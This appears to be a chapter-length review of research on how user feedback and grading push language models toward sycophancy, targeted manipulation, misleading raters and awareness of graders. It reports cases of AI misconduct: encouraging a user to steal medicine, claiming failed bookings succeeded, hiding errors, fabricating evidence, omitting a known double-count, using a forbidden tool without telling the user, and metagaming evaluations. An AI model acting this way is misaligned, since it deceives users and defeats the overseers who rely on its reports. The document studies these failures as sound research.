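
A chatbot that treats everyone alike does best by being honest. Validation pays only if the chatbot can tell users apart.

The average gain of 0.02 understates how strongly training can favour validation in a single conversation. The policy-gradient update depends on how an answer's reward compares with what the model usually earns on that prompt. With a user from the 2%, validation earns a full point more than honesty, so the update favours it as strongly as if every user were like this one. Learning is slower because such conversations are rare. Updates from the other 98% counteract it only to the extent that the network processes both kinds of user in the same way, and chat models already infer a good deal about people from small clues.

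The chatbot also has to target accurately. If it validates a share $h$ of the 2% and a share $f$ of everyone else, its average reward is $0.02h-0.98f$, which is positive only if $h$ is more than 49 times $f$. If it validates 90% of the small group and 1% of the others, its average reward is about +0.008. If it validates 5% of the others instead, the average falls to about $-0.031$. Targeting a small group therefore increases reward only when there are fairly reliable signs of who belongs to it.

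### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an experiment much like this one. They call users *gameable* if harmful means can bring them to give positive feedback. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users in four settings:

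| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drink or theft, and hopes for encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | The user is unsure about a risky step, such as trying gambling | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
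| Politics | The user's question gives away their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the model being trained replied to a sample of them, and a simulated user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which uses individual good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The next round used the updated model.

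Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wanted to hear that it was acceptable to take medicine from work and sell it to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

In these first runs every user was gameable. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate an uncomfortable truth more highly than empty reassurance. They then mixed gameable users with others who gave harmful encouragement low ratings, and gave the model notes about each user, like the memory some chatbots keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour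 in those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

Further experiments used an even mix of the two groups and varied the clue that distinguished them. In one, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they reacted during the conversation. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Under the simple scoring above, these rates would gain substantial reward in an even mix but lose 0.18 per conversation if only 2% of users were gameable. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates themselves to change with the mix.

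In another variation, the only difference between the users was that the gameable ones liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible. The researchers suggest that a word like "gullible" makes the model more careful at first, so it produces fewer harmful replies for training to reinforce.

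The colour result limits what the study can tell us about user models, because training evidently needs only a clue that goes with better ratings to produce targeting. A model could learn to validate people who like red without representing them as easily led or as having any particular beliefs. The researchers compare the outcome to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, except that here nobody planted it. They studied what the model wrote and not its activations, so the experiment is good evidence of targeting but much weaker evidence that the model understood whom it was targeting.

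The model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. Williams and colleagues gave one of the trained models a private scratchpad, which it didn't have during training, and compared its reasoning about two versions of the same user, one with gameable traits and one without. It almost always justified encouraging the gameable version by citing that user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the situation. It was often willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own good, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. The team calls this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who build arguments for what they already want to do. The reasoning may be a rationalisation that has little to do with how the network chose its answer.

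### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety data into the training made little difference to the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when that data made up three quarters of the total.

They also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed this even though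 the researchers had told it in its instructions that users couldn't see the errors.

Standard tests showed little sign of the problem. Scores for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people at the cost of accuracy or their interests, often did not change after training. For the model trained with 2% gameable users, they were the same as before training. This is expected when a model targets particular users, because the test questions contain no sign that the person asking is one of them. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the therapy behaviour largely intact, so a developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

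The study has clear limits. Its users were language models told how to react. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting the harmful choice always led to a good experience, which the researchers describe as unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are small and old by current standards. A stronger model might be better at resisting the incentive or at exploiting it. Repeating the experiment with vulnerable people would be hard to justify, so evidence about real users has to come mostly from products already in use.

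### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

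According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's early assessment, these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

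Some made-up numbers show how changes that look harmless could have this effect. Suppose flattery loses 0.3 points on the main signal and gains 0.5 in thumbs-up. If training gives weight $w$ to the clicks and $1-w$ to the main signal, flattery pays when

$$0.5\,w>0.3\,(1-w),\quad\text{that is, when } w>0.375$$

The honest answer would still score higher if the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.35, but a further rise to 0.4 would put the flattering answer ahead. Each increase might look minor by itself.

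OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and they missed the problem. The update did well in a small user trial, but the trial measured things like thumbs-up rates and usage, so it had the same weakness as the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

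Because this happened in a real product with real users, it is stronger evidence than any simulation that feedback from users can push a model towards pleasing them. We don't know how much of the change came from the clicks, since OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that removes only that signal. There is also no evidence that the model targeted particular users. If most people prefer a little flattery, a model can get more reward by flattering everyone, without any user model. OpenAI observed that memory of the user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

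### What users approve of

Benchmarks measure sycophancy in exchanges of a few sentences. A larger concern is whether people approve of conversations that leave them worse off. To investigate this, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool that kept the text private to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values.

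Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe potential for distorting reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, the model affirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them or that they had a special spiritual identity. Cases were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm had above-average thumbs-up rates. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model for Anthropic-style training, one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts written for the test, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. So replacing user ratings with a reward model doesn't automatically remove the incentive to give such answers.

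Some users sent messages that the model had drafted for them and later regretted it, complaining that the words weren't their own. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have rewarded the draft, and the later regret would not have changed that reward. But the approval rates show only a correlation, and the team allows that they might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

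The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more, so the rise isn't necessarily due to newer models.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it affects people's beliefs and decisions. Its experiments involve participants in the United States, Britain and India, and cover public policy, finance and health. Approval rates and flagged transcripts don't measure whether a model changed anyone's mind, and a sycophancy score measures at most the use of manipulative tactics.

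### Reporting what the rater will believe

Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn what raters in general will believe.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows it. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense contain the information that the camera is no longer reliable.

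The developers could therefore train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch videos and write down the answers, and the reporter learns to match them. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which puts the network's inferences about the vault into words, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as the answer.

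If people label every training example correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so training favours neither. If people make mistakes, training favours the simulator. For example, if they mislabel 30 of 1,000 examples, the direct translator's answers differ from 30 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator's answers match all 1,000 because it reproduces people's mistakes too. Better raters can at most eliminate the simulator's advantage.

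The same holds for the buggy median function. The translator points out the missing sort whether or not the rater would notice it. The simulator points it out only if the rater would notice, and otherwise confirms that the function works. A developer who sees only the ratings would conclude that the simulator is better.

Christiano and colleagues find one argument for optimism plausible at first sight. The network has already worked out what is going on, so the most natural way for it to answer may be to put that into words. To simulate a person, it would also need to know what people notice and miss. But a network trained on human writing knows much of this, and translating an unfamiliar internal representation into human terms may be harder than imitating a person.

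Developers could also reward some property that only the translator has. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the network's internal state, on the theory that a simulator ignores most of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a simulator could get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being any more truthful.

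Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, rejecting a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument therefore doesn't estimate how often real training produces a human simulator. A real model could also report its own conclusions on some subjects and what raters expect on others.

### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes part of this worry mathematically. In its setup, an AI system sees everything, but the rater sees only some of it. For example, a coding agent might run dozens of commands while the rater reads a short log. The rater infers what probably happened in the unseen parts and bases the score on that belief.

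In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide any error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a probability $p$ that it failed and the agent hid the failure, and a probability $1-p$ that the agent never tried.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the rater, not trying is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it takes longer to find. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success looks the same in the log either way. An agent that leaves errors visible earns an average of $(10-5)/2=2.5$. Hiding them is truly worth $(10-6)/2=2$, but a rater who sees an empty log scores it at $-6p$. At $p=0.2$ the apparent average is

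$$\frac{10-1.2}{2}=4.4$$

Training would therefore favour hiding errors, although the rater would be better off seeing them. With these numbers, honesty scores higher only if a rater who sees an empty log is more than 83% sure that something failed, and few people are that suspicious.

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases this error on average and scores better as a result. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the AI system gives up true value to avoid looking bad. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

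Their main theorem compares a policy that is best in the rater's judgment with one that is truly best, where neither is best by both standards. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof covers fully optimised policies, which real training never produces, so it shows which direction feedback pushes a model but not how far the model will go.

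An agent could learn to hide errors without knowing anything about the rater, simply because runs with hidden errors scored well. If the agent does represent what raters can see, it can also hide errors in a kind of log that never appeared in training. Lang and Forré later developed an approach that models the rater's beliefs. This can remove some of the incentive to hide errors, but in the installation example some ambiguity remains even when the developer knows those beliefs exactly.

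### Did training mislead real raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading experiment with people. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the stories, the team tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on public ratings of chatbots. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because human checkers in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

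Then 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. In the table, the error rate is how often they judged wrongly, and the false-positive rate is how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task | Change in approval | Error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
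|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models more often after training, but the models became hardly any more accurate. On the stories, the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a checker wrote, while the original models' wrong programs usually failed the first one. The checkers were no lazier, and they spent slightly more time on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

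Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, re-examined the code and found serious problems. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them off after about 480. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story, so the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

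They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result apparently depended on more than one part of the setup.

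*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team argues that shortening texts is common where computing power is limited, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, and it matches the situation Lang and colleagues analysed. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the language model, which left persuasion as almost the only way to earn more reward. The story results show what can happen when a model can't work out the right answer and its grader can't tell whether the answer is right, but they are poor evidence about ordinary training.

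The programming result has held up better, though nobody has repeated it. The training program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat any of the human studies. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll, one of the three, also co-led the work on simulated users.

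Even if the programming result is right, the model may not have represented its raters. Training rewarded it for passing simple tests, and the people who later checked its programs also wrote simple tests, so it could have misled them just by learning to pass such tests. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers with a probing method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on this model it did little better than guessing. The method may have been too weak, or the model may have contained no clear signal that its answer was wrong. In the second case, it was not a human simulator concealing the error.

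Raters may still be misled when they have more opportunity to check a model's answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also suggest that an earlier success in this field was probably due in part to people answering for themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works only while the model is usually right about what the rater doesn't know.

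### Would an informed user agree?

An accurate user model also helps users. A novice needs a longer explanation of the missing sort than an expert does, so a language model that couldn't tell them apart would serve one of them badly. Some apparent sycophancy may come from a poor user model, if the language model mistakes someone who wants facts for someone who wants comfort. Choi and colleagues argue that better user models let a language model earn more reward both legitimately and by exploiting people. Their rule about what a fully informed user would endorse is meant to separate the two.

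The rule handles several of the cases above well. Someone whose booking failed would not endorse a message saying it had succeeded. A user may enjoy a chatbot's political agreement, but would probably stop valuing it after learning that the chatbot agrees just as warmly with their opponents. This is a good sign that the agreement wasn't serving the user. A novice would still value a longer explanation after learning that the chatbot had adapted it to them.

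The "fully informed" standard is harder to apply to the pharmacist. She already knows that the medicine isn't hers and that she has spent too much on tickets, and she is asking for permission anyway. More facts might not change her mind that evening. The standard gives the right verdict only if "fully informed" includes how she will feel about it in a year, or what she would want if she weren't addicted. That reading is defensible, but someone then has to judge which of her wishes count, and they can't work that out from her behaviour. The same difficulty arises with the people who regretted sending messages that a chatbot wrote, since they would have given one answer before sending them and another afterwards.

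The rule also ignores the interests of everyone except the user. The pharmacist's employer has an interest in the medicine, and a fraudster would endorse an assistant that adapts to fraud. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that some frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. One clue is the e-mail address that some coding tools place in the prompt. The researcher might well approve of this treatment, but someone else using the researcher's address would approve of it too.

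Choi and colleagues propose showing people what the model has inferred about them, so that they can object. This would work for a note such as "gullible and easily persuaded", but not for the model that learned to target people who like red, because users would see nothing wrong with "favourite colour: red". To judge how the model used that preference, they would also need to see how it would have answered if they had preferred blue.

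## The grader model: awareness of being scored

A language model can mislead its raters without representing them, for example by learning to write programs that pass simple tests. But some recent models write about how their work will be scored even when the task doesn't mention scoring. Researchers have also found signs that these models' activations represent a grader when the models wrote nothing about one.

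Expecting a hidden test can lead a model to write better code, as when it adds the missing sort to the median function. It could also lead the model to fix only what it expects the test to check.

### Being scored, being tested and cheating

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines *grader awareness* as a model's reasoning about a grader or reward that will evaluate the correctness of its approach to a task. The grader can be another language model or a fixed program. When Anthropic measures grader awareness in what a model writes, it excludes tasks whose prompts describe the grading, because models are expected to reason about a grader in those tasks.

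In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the broader term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the task presents. In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their character does. A model's reasoning about checking doesn't count as metagaming if the task itself describes all the checking that will happen.

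Metagaming differs from evaluation awareness, which is a model's belief that someone is testing it. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor could catch a violation is metagaming, whether it thinks it is in a test, in training or in ordinary use, or has no view on which. In the transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model often used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, so the researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether it believed it was in a test. A model can also correctly recognise a safety test but be wrong about the scoring, for instance by concluding that the test rewards obedience when it rewards refusing a dangerous instruction.

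NIST, the US government's standards institute, counts a solution to an evaluation task as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. By this definition, a model can cheat without thinking about a grader, for example by opening an answer file that it believes is part of the task.

A model can also think about graders without cheating. Anthropic reviewed 350 transcripts of Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity and AI-research tests, and found 16 in which the model noticed a way to score more points and decided against it, for example because it would be "gaming" the test. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, but earned reward by cheating in only about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding tasks. Attempts to cheat were much more common, at about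 20% of episodes on one set of tasks, so the low figure partly reflects how seldom cheating earned reward.

### The training run behind o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This part came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. They tested versions of the model from different points in the run with alignment evaluations, which give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model records values that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. In another, it is given an impossible coding problem and might claim to have solved it.

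On these evaluations, the share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training run. The model can't have learned this by practising on such tests, because the run contained none. On difficult engineering tasks, such remarks stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by a monitor that read the model's written reasoning, increased on both kinds of task.

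Training seems to have made the model raise the subject of testing more often without making it better at recognising tests. Its ability to tell test transcripts from real ones, when asked afterwards, did not improve significantly over the same period.

Longer reasoning can't explain the increase in metagaming in the log test, because the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed roughly constant. Length may have contributed elsewhere, since a model that writes more will mention more of everything.

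The most informative comparison changed the model's incentives. The model was told it was in an evaluation and then answered quiz questions. In the standard version, scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, while in the other version, scoring below that threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the standard version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. If this were just a verbal habit of mentioning evaluations, it should have grown in both versions. The model seems to have reasoned about the evaluation when the consequences of a good score conflicted with the request to answer well.

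There is some evidence that the model's talk about being scored affected what it did. As training went on, it reasoned more often about "reward", and it sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", rare early in the run, became more frequent and more often referred to something outside the story. On the tests the researchers examined most closely, the model used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. The researchers had to read extensively by hand to find such terms, and a search for "grader" would have missed some of them.

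More metagaming did not reliably mean better or worse behaviour. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like to have and must then give a copy to a safety board. The model came to consider many more possibilities about who might be checking and what would be rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. In many of the other alignment tests, this rate rose or stayed high.

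Reinforcement learning can be expected to encourage such reasoning because it makes a model more likely to write guesses about the grader that lead to high-scoring answers. A guess about hidden tests can help on many graded tasks, whatever their subject. Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that large amounts of reinforcement learning on capable models might therefore select for metagaming in general. They also report the same increase in more recent OpenAI training runs.

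### After safety training, and in ordinary use

The alignment training OpenAI gave o3 before release had very different effects on metagaming across tests. On the impossible coding task, the rate of metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% at the end of the capabilities run to 58.3% in the released model. On the quiz with an incentive to do badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

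The log result may be a success, if the model stopped falsifying logs because it learned to care about accurate records and so had little reason to think about who was checking. But it may instead have learned what this kind of test rewards and stopped writing about it. The transcripts would look the same either way, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on ways to distinguish the two explanations.

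They make a related point about alignment training in general. When it penalises a model that has guessed wrongly about the scoring, the smallest change that fixes the problem may be to improve that guess. The model would then behave well wherever it expected that kind of scoring, but its behaviour elsewhere would be hard to predict.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. A monitor flagged it, and human reviewers confirmed it, in about 0.01% of recent conversations between OpenAI staff and the company's coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the replies in a sample from ChatGPT. The figures come from different models and count different things, so they can't be compared with each other. They also cover only reasoning that the models wrote down and the monitor caught. Still, the gap between 0.03% and more than half of the samples on some tests is far too big for the monitor's misses alone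 to explain. The model didn't show awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

### Looking for the grader in the activations

A model can represent a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this unspoken grader awareness in training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, then studied it at greater length in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards.

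The study covered coding tasks used in training, which Anthropic sorts into two sets according to how easily a model could earn extra reward by exploiting a language-model grader. Anthropic also distinguishes *nominal* awareness, a passive belief that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, in which the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions and acts to satisfy the grader. For the median function, a model that thinks "this is a graded exercise" would show nominal awareness, and one that thinks "the grader will like it if I point out how carefully I followed the instructions" would show exploitative awareness.

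To measure unspoken grader awareness, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's output in each transcript and used a natural language autoencoder to turn the activations at those tokens into short descriptions. A judge marked the descriptions that mentioned a grader. A second judge, a Claude model, read these descriptions with a summary of the task and the transcript, and decided whether the transcript showed this awareness and, if so, which kind.

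Some arithmetic shows why the second judge matters. If a share $p$ of the tokens in a transcript would produce a description that mentions a grader, the chance that a sample of 50 contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

With $p$ at 1% this is about 39%, and with $p$ at 5% it is about 92%, so the method will often miss a brief thought about the grader. The same formula applies to false descriptions, which these decoders are known to produce. If the decoder falsely described a grader at 1% of tokens, about 39% of transcripts would contain at least one false description, and the result would depend on how well the second judge rejected these.

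Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the set of tasks where the grader was easier to exploit, and exploitative awareness appeared almost nowhere else. If the decoder were only making up descriptions, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern, unless something about those tasks led it to produce false mentions of graders.

As a check, the researchers computed contrastive vectors from pairs of short sentences, such as one saying that the assistant is writing code in a training episode and will be graded, and one saying only that it is writing code. For each vector $v$, they measured how closely the activation $h_t$ at each sampled token pointed in that direction, after subtracting the average activation $\bar h$:

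$$\cos(h_t-\bar h,\;v)=\frac{(h_t-\bar h)^\top v}{\|h_t-\bar h\|\,\|v\|}$$

The values were higher on the more exploitable tasks. That comparison is weak by itself, because the two sets of tasks differ in many ways and $v$ might respond to any of them. A comparison within the exploitable set is stronger evidence: transcripts in which the decoder found grader awareness also scored higher than the rest. The vector contains no language model that could invent an explanation, so this agreement is decent evidence that the decoder was detecting something real.

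Anthropic also tried a third method, sparse autoencoders, but couldn't measure grader awareness with it. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoders had no suitable features or that its procedure for interpreting features was inadequate, and suggests that the idea of a grader may combine too many concepts to show up as a single feature. The failure doesn't contradict the other results, but it leaves them with less independent support than they might have had.

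Grader awareness grew during training, mainly on the exploitable tasks. Nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor searched only the model's written reasoning for references to instructions that the task didn't contain. It also flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the decoder did.

Anthropic warns that the version of the model behind these results differed from the released Mythos 5 in important ways, and that results for the released model could be significantly different. The company made no changes to training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness.

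### Turning the grader down

Anthropic tested whether these representations affected behaviour by steering against them. The researchers computed three vectors from sentences like those above. One came from text that mentioned only a training environment and grading, and the other two came from text that described the assistant as exploiting a language model that judges its work. They steered the activations away from each vector at every layer, using a strength low enough that output quality barely dropped. As a control, they computed a vector from two sentences about a train at a station.

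Steering against grader awareness made three habits less frequent in the text that the model wrote for users: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. The steering also lowered the model's reward for its behaviour on the same tasks, and the vector with the most specific wording about exploiting a judge lowered it most.

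The drop in reward is the most important part of this result because it suggests that the representation of a grader was helping the model earn reward, in which case the policy gradient would strengthen it. The model earned that reward for fairly trivial things, though. The researchers didn't measure other effects systematically, but they found that steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, and had less influence on the content of its solutions or how it implemented them. If this applies to the repaired median function, the steered model would still add the missing sort but write less about how careful it had been.

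Those words are a small example of a model writing for its grader in text addressed to its user. The user may find them harmless or slightly annoying, but has no way of knowing they were meant for the grader.

In OpenAI's earlier steering experiments, Schoen and Nitishinskaya used vectors that contrasted "evaluation" with "deployment" on versions of o3, with mixed effects on misaligned behaviour. In some tests, steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. They take this to support their view that the contrast between testing and real use is the wrong concept for this model. Anthropic's vectors, which were about grading, had a more consistent effect. The two sets of experiments used different models and behaviours, so this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that networks represent being scored separately from being tested.

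Anthropic also found little grader awareness in transcripts of real coding work inside the company. The model therefore responded to something that distinguishes training tasks from real ones. To find out what it was, the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, making the requests more natural and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in practice. The edits reduced the three habits and the reward but only modestly reduced the decoded grader awareness, so something besides the grader model must also have encouraged these habits in training.

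Grader awareness is a concern for two reasons, and the study mostly addresses the first. A model may learn to behave in a rewarded way only when it expects a grader, so that the behaviour doesn't carry over to real use. The steering results and the low levels in real work give some evidence of this for the three habits. A model might also learn a general tendency to exploit whatever standard it is judged by. Anthropic found no serious increase in misaligned behaviour when it steered against grader awareness, and argues that its alignment tests should have revealed such a tendency. It acknowledges that a direct test would be to steer *towards* grader awareness and look for more exploitation, which it did not do.

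### Later Claude models

For the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026, Anthropic ran a similar decoder over transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning. The first main pattern the card listed was tasks that the model represented as graded. In one such task, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that its method would count a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions decoded at the same point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the task didn't mention a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

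In another case, from internal use, the model fetched a web page with a tool that its instructions had ruled out, and didn't tell the user. The decoded descriptions suggested that it was considering how a grader would see this, even though the conversation was not part of training. So grader awareness sometimes occurs outside training, and here it accompanied behaviour that the user would have wanted to know about. Opus 5 was less likely than three other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which is another reason not to use spoken evaluation awareness as a measure of unspoken grader awareness.

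In a contrasting example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 behaved well in a test with a simulated user who had become heavily dependent on it over many months. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept directing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. The decoded descriptions still referred to "a reward-model scoring example" and to a synthetic conversation under evaluation. The transcript doesn't show whether the model would have behaved as well without that representation. Both this example and the expense audit come from small selections of flagged transcripts, so they show that unspoken grader modelling happens but give little evidence of how often.

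For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also measured how often the model mentioned a grader in its output during training. In long coding episodes, the rate was high from the start and stayed roughly flat. On matched coding tasks, it was similar to Opus 5's. In environments meant to train alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness in those environments more worrying than in coding, because a model that knows what alignment graders look for could undermine oversight.

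The flat trend may not contradict the growth found in June, because the two studies measured different things on different models. The September analysis also separated long episodes from short ones, because long episodes contained much more talk of graders and the typical length changed over the run. Suppose the model mentions a grader in 20% of short episodes and 60% of long ones, and the share of long episodes rises from 30% to 70%. The overall rate then climbs from 32% to 48%, although the rate within each group stays the same. If a study doesn't control for length, any increase it finds could be partly due to a change in length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's log test avoids this problem because the length hardly changed.

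According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Such remarks had declined in Opus 5, but that decline evidently did not continue.

### What does talk of graders show?

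Much of the evidence from o3 depends on interpreting its written reasoning, and not everyone accepts OpenAI's interpretation. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a combative post on the forum LessWrong, re-examines the published transcripts in which metagaming has "supposedly occurred".

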